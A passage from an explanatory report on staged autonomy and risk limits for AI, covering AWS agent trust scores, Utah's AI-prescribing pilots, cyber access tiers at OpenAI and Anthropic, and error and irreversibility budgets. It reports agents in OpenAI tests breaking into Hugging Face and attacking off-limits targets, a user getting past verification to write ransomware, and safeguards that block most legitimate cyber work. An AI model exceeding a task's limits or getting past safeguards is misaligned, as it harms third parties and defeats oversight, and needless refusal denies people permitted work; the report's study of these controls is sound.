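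Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, come closer to a rule. Their four levels run from suggesting actions to acting alone and reporting afterwards, and an agent must pass more test scenarios, with a higher pass mark, to qualify for each higher level. They leave engineers to choose the number of scenarios and the pass mark, and one of their cases suggests how hard that would be. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Both misses came from one faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and extra tests on names without accents would not have revealed it, however many were run.

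### A score that promotes and demotes agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a numerical scheme in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Each agent has a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, and the score determines its tier. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
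|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | None: every agent starts here | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Anything, with audits afterwards |

Promotion is slow because the score has to stay above the entry mark for the whole 50-action window. Demotion is immediate if the safety measure falls below a fixed floor, or if the system detects that someone has slipped hostile instructions to the agent. The five-point gap between the scores for entering and leaving a tier stops an agent from switching back and forth between two tiers. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety measure can't exceed 70.

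The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken demotion wastes some reviewing time, whereas a mistaken promotion can lead to the loss of anything the agent is able to destroy. The score is less convincing, because it counts failures without regard to their severity. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, one error in 50 takes two points off accuracy and half a point off the total, whether the agent misspelled a supplier's name or paid $1 million into the wrong account. An agent could get seven of its last 50 tasks wrong and still score 96.5, enough for full access, if it scored perfectly on everything else. The separate safety floor is meant to prevent this sort of averaging, but AWS gives no figure for it.

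### What 50 clean actions can show

Even if the agent makes no errors in a window of 50 actions, its true error rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The payments agent makes 50 payments in a little over one working day, and a 6% error rate would mean 600 bad payments a year, costing $3 million. If the score has to hold until new actions have replaced every action in the window, the evidence covers about 100 actions and the bound falls to 3%.

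An agent that errs once in ten actions has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake, so the window will catch plainly bad agents. It is much worse at ranking decent ones. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions has a 95% chance of a clean window, and one that errs once in 100 still has a 61% chance.

An agent's actions in one tier also differ from those that promotion allows next. On probation it can only read and list, so its first 50 actions provide no evidence about whether it writes safely. In the supervised tier, people approve the high-risk actions, so its record there covers only how it behaves under supervision. AWS partly compensates by testing every change to an agent's instructions or tools in a separate environment, where one unauthorised action in an adversarial case blocks the release. In live use, the system also mixes in a few artificial cases with known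 right answers, which measure performance without relying on a reviewer to notice errors.

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, and nothing the agent writes can change that. The agent's owner can still edit the thresholds, because they are "configuration, not code". AWS offers its tier boundaries as a starting template and doesn't derive them, or the figure of 50, from any rate of harm.

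### How Utah stages permission to prescribe

Utah has applied staged permission to AI prescribing for patients. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for a single company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the waiver, which for prescribing means the Division of Professional Licensing. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

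The first prescribing pilot went to Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but has signatures from October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system looks up their latest prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug. Even with these limits, it could renew 191 drugs, including blood thinners such as apixaban, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

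Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further, because the AI makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their face and receive a treatment recommendation for mild to moderate acne. The Office restricts the AI to low-risk creams and gels. "Hard stops" block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

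Published accounts of Nolla's stages differ. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL reported that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage uses a monthly sample of at least 10%. The Office also requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases" before the second stage, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

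A third company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published pass marks for it too.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Physician approves first | 250 patients (later 250 prescriptions per drug group) | 250 requests | 100 patients |
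| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient, or about 500 more |
| Final stage | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample, or at least 10% a month |
| Pass mark to advance | None in the original agreement | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the physician starts as an approver of every decision and ends as an observer who reviews a few.

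### What 100 or 500 patients can show

If 100 patients pass through without harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3%. After 500 patients the bound is 0.6%. The chance of seeing no cases at all depends on how common the harm is:

| True rate of harm | No case in 100 patients | No case in 250 | No case in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

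These counts are large enough to catch common mistakes. If the AI chose the wrong cream for one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include an example. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably go unseen through all 500. Ruling out harm more frequent than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no harm to any of them.

How much this matters depends on the drug. Doctors have prescribed Nolla's creams for decades and know their side effects. The pilot has to establish how often the AI treats someone a doctor would have turned away, such as a pregnant patient or one whose spots aren't acne. The hard stops cover some of these cases, but few patients will trigger them. If five of the first 100 do and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate on hard stops could still be as high as 45%.

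Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If there were no errors, the error rate for similar cases would be at most 0.03%. But KSL did not report how many errors there were, and the test cases may not have included a 16-year-old who claims to be 18.

The original Doctronic rule was weaker than its count of 250 patients suggests, because that is fewer than two patients for each of the 191 drugs, and success with eye drops is little evidence of safety with blood thinners. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. The Office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement has at least nine drug classes, so if the groups match those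 classes, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. Even so, 250 prescriptions without harm in a group would still be consistent with a harm rate of 1.2%, which is high for blood thinners.

The pilots measure how often physicians agree with the AI, rather than how often its decisions are harmful. Physicians can agree with a bad renewal, as the testers of Claude Code did with dangerous commands. If physicians spotted only half of the harmful decisions, the 1.2% would double. The state could measure how many they spot by planting a few unsafe renewals in the review queue, as AWS plants artificial cases among an agent's tasks.

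The agreement rate also weights every disagreement equally. Legion's first pass mark permits four disagreements in 250 requests, and four minor disagreements about the length of a refill would count the same as four about patients with signs of mania. Doctronic grades its disagreements by medical risk, which is more informative than the percentage.

The final stage adds little protection, though it can still reveal a decline in quality. A 10% sample can find at most a tenth of the harmful renewals, and only after the pharmacy has received them. If a company handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is harmful, a 10% sample would find a harmful renewal about once every ten months, and a 5% sample about once every 20 months, which is longer than the 12-month agreement.

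At least some of the remaining renewals would still be monitored. Doctronic's proposal has a second language model review every interaction, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, may refer it to a doctor. The agreement sets no maximum miss rate for either check, so it's impossible to say how much they add.

### Who chose the counts

Doctronic's figures of 250 and 1,000 come from the company's proposal, which the state attached to the agreement. The proposal lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a case, but it sets no passing scores. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy denies that companies set their own benchmarks. It says companies may propose them, but the Office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinicians.

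That is a real check, though it doesn't explain the numbers. Legion has the same two counts as Doctronic for a different set of drugs, so the counts look more like round figures than calculated ones. Nolla has a lower count, although the Office acknowledges that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one, and says it demands more evidence as the risk rises. Acne creams are much safer than blood thinners, so 100 patients may be defensible. To defend the number, the state would have to name the rate of serious error it can tolerate. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000, for example, would require 3,000 cases without a serious error.

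### Results so far and the doctors' objections

About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, the company's analyses rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that people could deliberately exploit, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the AI combined with physician review.

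ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports later figures, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The referral rate suggests caution, but it also limits how much labour the system can save.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It also complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it.

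The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the Division and the Office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that the AI carries out a full assessment before each renewal. Patients must still see a clinician regularly. The directors declined to suspend the pilot because, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill, it was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

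This answers the request for an immediate suspension but not the underlying objection. The pilot is meant to test whether physician review can end, and the board was worried about patients who go without that review. The promise of regular clinician visits is a more relevant reply, and its value depends on how many refills a patient can get between visits.

Doctronic bases its case on what happens without the AI. It points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Its co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. If many patients run out of pills while they wait for a doctor, a renewal system that makes a few errors could still save lives. The pilot isn't well designed to test this, because it uses physicians' decisions as the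 standard and doesn't measure how often physicians renew wrongly.

The company also cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Pavelle co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

The question of what to compare the AI with came up again in May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The Office examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record, and compared the advantages of access with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The board has since gained more influence. Its working group on AI now meets regularly with the Office, and KSL reported that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

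### Whether the state can stop a pilot

The state can legally stop a pilot at any time. Either the Office or Doctronic may end their agreement whenever it chooses and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply to the company again. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, it must present a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the Office finds the plan inadequate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, limits the waiver to the services in Nolla's proposal and requires both sides to sign any change to the safety protocol.

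Pilots like Nolla's also have an automatic trigger. The company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and the report pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. Of all the thresholds in the Utah pilots, this one comes closest to binding, because its consequence is fixed in advance and a state agency can enforce it. However, the state relies heavily on the company to find and report these events, and a patient who reacts badly to a cream may just stop using it without telling anyone. Audits by outside firms and complaints from patients provide some independent information.

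The rules for moving between stages are less rigid. A company must meet the benchmarks to advance, but it also needs the Office's approval, so officials can hold back a company that has met them. The Office has no financial stake in the companies, but its mandate is to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it isn't entirely neutral about whether its pilots succeed.

Harmed patients can sue, so the companies and their insurers have a reason to be careful whatever the state does. Nolla may not disclaim liability in its terms of service, and the Office requires participants to carry insurance that covers AI errors or to self-insure. The physicians' position is less clear. The Office says their licensing standards are unchanged, and every prescription carries a physician's name. But in Doctronic's agreement, the Division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician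 who only lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient.

In its reply to the board, the Division claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it misses its safety benchmarks. When the board asked for a suspension, officials could refuse without much risk because physicians were still approving every refill. Deciding whether to suspend the pilot would be harder in the final stage, when thousands of patients would depend on the service for their medication and no physician would review most of their renewals.

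## Access tiers for models with strong cyber capabilities

With access tiers, a company lets some people do more with its models than others, depending on who they are, whom they work for and what they plan to do. Utah's pilots instead loosen supervision as the AI system itself builds up a record. An approved user gets a more capable model or weaker safeguards, and usually accepts closer monitoring in return. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's version as giving users unfiltered models in exchange for more surveillance.

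Cybersecurity needs access tiers because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders write exploits to learn which flaws are serious, and companies hire "red teams" to attack their systems as a real intruder would. Claude Code's auto mode did badly on commands whose safety depended on the user's intent, and the user's identity is one source of evidence about that intent.

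Without such evidence, a company has to block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models "block most cyber work". The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to explain malware that was searching for Claude Code's own files. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes a session in which the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 partway through an answer and switched the work to a weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set them off without typing anything suspicious.

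### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme early in 2026. Since August it has had two tiers, under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and advanced vulnerability research.

A risky request to an OpenAI model can fail in two ways. Software around the model may block it, or the model may refuse because of its training. Blue removes the first obstacle on some models, while Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

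| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests, though it helps with ordinary defensive work that the outer filters would otherwise block. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Such a tool could be useful to a tester working on a client's laptop or to a thief with a stolen one. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help.

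Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models. Individuals with Blue access still had standard safeguards on the stronger Astra models and needed Red access to get fewer refusals there. Every Red organisation could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval.

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" when deciding whom to admit. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key. They can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals in August. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the process for businesses. The identity-checking company Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks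 eligibility itself. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Even after approval, restrictions loosen only when an administrator switches on Daybreak for particular people or projects. They may use it only for internal security work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI monitors use and still blocks some requests. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, activities still blocked for verified users in May included stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems without authorisation.

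### The release of GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI rates both models Critical, the highest cybersecurity rating in its frontier safety policy. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine.

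OpenAI first released the model to a select group of Red customers and planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the early users. By default, requests sent through OpenAI's API must come from internet addresses the customer has registered. Customers that have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of their data generally need to set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing, before they can use the model through the API.

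Google has taken a similar approach. Its Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### How OpenAI withdraws access

The clearest grounds for losing individual access are lapses in account security. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a user can lose approval by turning off the required security settings or by no longer having a qualifying key on the account. Even after fixing the problem, the user has to verify their identity again and go through another review to regain access, and that review may end in refusal. Customer support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

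OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some Blue accounts because of a fault in its own verification process. It corrected the fault, apologised and invited the affected users to reapply under the current rules. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing access without explanation a day after the welcome email. It isn't clear whether the same fault was responsible.

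### Anthropic's restricted releases and exemptions

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They got it through Project Glasswing, which was for organisations that secure the most critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted users apply for exemptions from the classifiers on Anthropic's public models.

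On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into a programme with three tiers, all of which include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) explains that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements.

| Tier | Who can join | Typical work or members |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
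| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and red teaming |
| Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government | Includes the former Glasswing members |

So the main difference between Anthropic's tiers is how much the classifiers block, while OpenAI also reserves whole models for its higher tier.

Applicants describe their security work, prove who they are and attest to their security controls. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days and places each applicant in the highest tier they qualify for. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organisation if it cannot verify the organisation or if the work is not mainly defensive. Anthropic also considers whether a foreign legal system could compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence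 or law enforcement customers.

Some requests stay off limits in every tier. Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, says Anthropic separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, from "high-risk dual-use" work with a clear defensive purpose. An exemption covers only dual-use work. But a security practitioner wrote in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that, once verified, he could write ransomware with Opus 4.7, which the prohibition was meant to prevent. This is one person's account of an older model.

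Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, and requires human review of automated safety flags. But organisations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention. In April, Anthropic's original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero retention as ineligible. Classifiers can still block requests from exempt customers as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored record to examine if someone later suspects misuse. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

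Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access, but doesn't specify what kind or amount of misuse would lead to each. The US government can also force Anthropic to withdraw access. Cyber Security News reports that on 12 June export-control orders forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline entirely to keep foreign nationals from using them, so even vetted customers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

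### No published error rate and no numerical threshold

The few published figures concern the size of the programmes. About 40 organisations have Mythos Preview. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* reports that OpenAI was expanding its programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber went to about 30 partners in June, according to CyberMaterial. Neither company's access terms include figures for applications, refusals, revocations or detected misuse, and there seem to be no public totals.

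Without these numbers, outsiders can't estimate how many attackers the vetting admits or how many defenders it turns away. Counts of refusals and revocations would help, but they wouldn't include attackers who passed undetected. To estimate how often vetting misses attackers, a company could hire testers to apply with false identities and invented employers.

No tier has a numerical risk threshold either, meaning a limit on how much harm approved users may cause, or how many bad applicants may get through, before the company tightens the tier. The rules do contain other numbers, such as the minimum age of 18 and Anthropic's deadline of 15 December for Defense Access members to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which are passwords that let programs use the model.

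OpenAI's security-key rule is closer to binding than anything either company has published about misuse, because OpenAI can observe whether an account has a key and the user knows in advance that losing the key can mean losing access. But OpenAI writes and enforces the rule itself. It has removed wrongly verified accounts, which shows that it will withdraw access when its checks fail, although cutting off individuals costs it much less than suspending a large corporate customer would.

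### The case for giving defenders a head start

Both companies argue that attackers will eventually have models this good, so defenders should find and fix as many flaws as possible first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the argument more broadly, criticising AI developers for avoiding offensive capabilities instead of using them for defence, as security teams have long done by attacking their own systems to learn how intruders might get in.

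The Firefox results support this. Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of the 81 vulnerabilities, so an attacker with a similar model next year won't be able to use those flaws against people who have updated their browser.

A head start is much less useful if defenders can't repair what they find. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had helped partners find many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. If a model finds 500 flaws in a month and the maintainers can repair 50, the other 450 are still there when attackers get a comparable model. A better measure of these programmes would be how many serious flaws users have patched by then.

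### Large firms, stolen accounts and private gatekeepers

O'Shei objects that tiers protect companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no such budgets. Independent maintainers then have to deal with whatever other people's tools find. Individuals can join Blue or Defense Access, but not the tiers for offensive testing. OpenAI offers subsidised access to open-source maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations, though *Apply for Daybreak access credits* promises neither funding nor model access. Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The scans may help volunteers more than an account would, because they don't have to learn to run the model. But volunteers still have to work through the results, so money for repairs matters as much as access.

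Even perfect vetting can't stop a thief from taking over an approved account. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and vetting catches nine of the ten but wrongly refuses 5% of the defenders. One attacker and about 9,500 defenders get in. If thieves take over one in 1,000 approved accounts each year, they gain nine or ten accounts, far more than the one account approved for an attacker. Stricter vetting would mostly turn away more defenders.

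The companies' security rules help protect against stolen credentials. A thief can't copy a physical security key through a fake login page. Someone who recovers an OpenAI account with a recovery key has to wait 48 hours, and Defense Access users who still rely on API keys must replace them every seven days. These measures do little against a dishonest employee with a valid login, so monitoring is the main protection there.

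The complaint that private companies are deciding who counts as trustworthy is harder to answer. OpenAI said in April that objective identity checks would avoid arbitrary gatekeeping. These checks can establish who an applicant is, but someone still has to judge whether the applicant will "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." The companies also have money at stake. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase business sales, which gives it a reason to approve and keep large customers. Involving the US government, as Specialized Access does, adds a public authority, but a hospital in Brazil may not consider that government any more neutral than Anthropic.

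An independent appeal would help, but neither company's terms offer an outside reviewer. OpenAI sometimes lets people retry a failed verification or reapply, but its own staff make the new decision. Anthropic included a section on appeals in an earlier version of its terms and admitted that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. The October version lists reasons for refusal but describes no appeal. Approved members can challenge individual blocks, and a September letter from Anthropic (2026) to one member links to a form for reporting suspected false alarms.

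### What an approved user's agent may do

Vetting reduces the chance that a user has bad intentions, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to misunderstand an honest user. A mistake may also do more harm after vetting, because approved users get models that are better at breaking into computer systems. In July, with no malicious user involved, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task they had been given.

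Both companies restrict which systems a customer may test, but mostly through rules that people are expected to follow. OpenAI's use of registered internet addresses limits where requests to the model can come from, but not which machines the agent can attack. In August OpenAI advised customers to run agents in isolated environments, and "strongly" encouraged those using its coding agent to switch from full access to a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. It did not require either. A Red customer could therefore let OpenAI's most permissive model act with very little supervision.

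GPT-6 Cyber's training addresses part of this problem. OpenAI tested whether the model stays within its assigned targets by giving it a difficult task surrounded by services that were deliberately easy to break into. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that the model attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it added safety instructions.

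That is a large improvement, and this number measures the agent rather than its user. It still doesn't show that the instructions make violations impossible. A rate of 0.07% implies at least 1,300 or so runs. If the test with instructions was only that large, then by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%. OpenAI also built the test around a known kind of incident, so the result may not carry over to other ways of exceeding a task's limits. OpenAI could make the figure part of its access rules by setting a violation rate at which it would withdraw the model or require supervision, but its Daybreak terms contain no such rate.

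## Numerical risk budgets for AI agents

Software companies already attach consequences to a failure rate when they manage outages. They set a target for how much of the time a service must work, and the failures the target allows are the service's error budget. Google Cloud, for example, aims for 99.9% availability for most customer workloads in a single zone, which leaves a budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

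*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how a team at Google might enforce such a budget. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except fixes for security issues and the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. Halting releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

Anyone can count the failures, and the policy states the consequence in advance, but the company keeps some discretion in practice. Disputes about the calculation go to the company's own chief technology officer. Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a last resort and suggests that teams first move effort from new features to reliability. In a Google Cloud scenario, half of a service's requests fail for an hour, which exhausts the 30-day budget, but feature releases pause only if engineers still can't explain the outage after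 a week.

Error budgets work well because outages are common and most do little damage. A team that exceeds its budget by ten minutes of downtime can learn from it and set a better target. Airlines and nuclear plants can't find an acceptable rate of disasters by trial and error, so their regulators had to set numerical limits another way.

### How aviation and nuclear power chose their numbers

In aviation, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit was based on past accidents, about 10% of which involved the aircraft's systems. That worked out at four accidents per 10 million hours, and the people setting the standard aimed for fewer than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they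 divided the target by 100.

The number therefore rests on an accident record, a wish to improve on it and a round-number guess. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses it. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the values date from the Concorde programme and remain because the resulting safety record is acceptable. The FAA also warns that meeting the number isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

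No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours through test flights. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation is invalid if one maintenance error can disable all three, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure.

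The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the risks people already face. Living near a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying in an accident or from cancer (Kadak, 2008). What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives yearly rates of about 50 accident deaths and 200 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, so the added yearly risk should be at most 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. Because deaths are hard to model, designers can use simpler targets, such as a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC has said that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so missing one doesn't automatically close a plant.

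Other regulators have mostly copied each other's numbers. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed thresholds across several industries and found few that came from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. The accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. These numbers are useful mainly because engineers have decades of data on the parts and a regulator checks the calculations.

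### The irreversibility budget

AI agents act often enough for a budget like Google's, but some of their actions can't be undone. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a budget for the damage that would remain after every attempt to reverse it.

The main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts up to $250,000 of exposure per trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, every agent has good reason to buy immediately. Each order passes its own check, but together they commit the company to a seven-figure position that nobody approved. Auto mode and the AWS trust score would also miss the combined exposure, because they evaluate one action or one agent at a time.

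Mohammadi treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. An action's residual loss is what the company would still lose after refunds, cancellations and other recovery within a set period. A cancelled draft order leaves almost no loss, but a signed long-term contract may leave a large one.

Nobody knows in advance how much the company will recover, so the system charges a cautious estimate, the amount that the loss will stay below 95% of the time. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. A $10,000 order therefore loses $2,500 on average, but one such order in 20 loses more than $5,200, so the system charges $5,200. The expected-loss formula would have charged $2,500.

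A separate program, not the agent, determines how much each action deducts from the risk budget. It identifies the type of action from evidence such as which tool the agent called and which address the request went to. If it can't identify the type, it deducts the largest amount that might apply. A hijacked agent therefore can't reduce the deduction by describing a nonrefundable payment as refundable.

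Every action draws on several budgets at once: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's. Before an action goes ahead, the system

1. works out the charge;
2. adds it to what each of these budgets has already spent or reserved;
3. refuses the action if any total would exceed its limit; and
4. otherwise reserves the charge in all of them in a single step, so that two agents can't both spend the last of the money.

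If the order goes through, the reservation becomes permanent. If someone cancels the order, the reserved amount returns to the budgets. All budgets refill after a fixed period.

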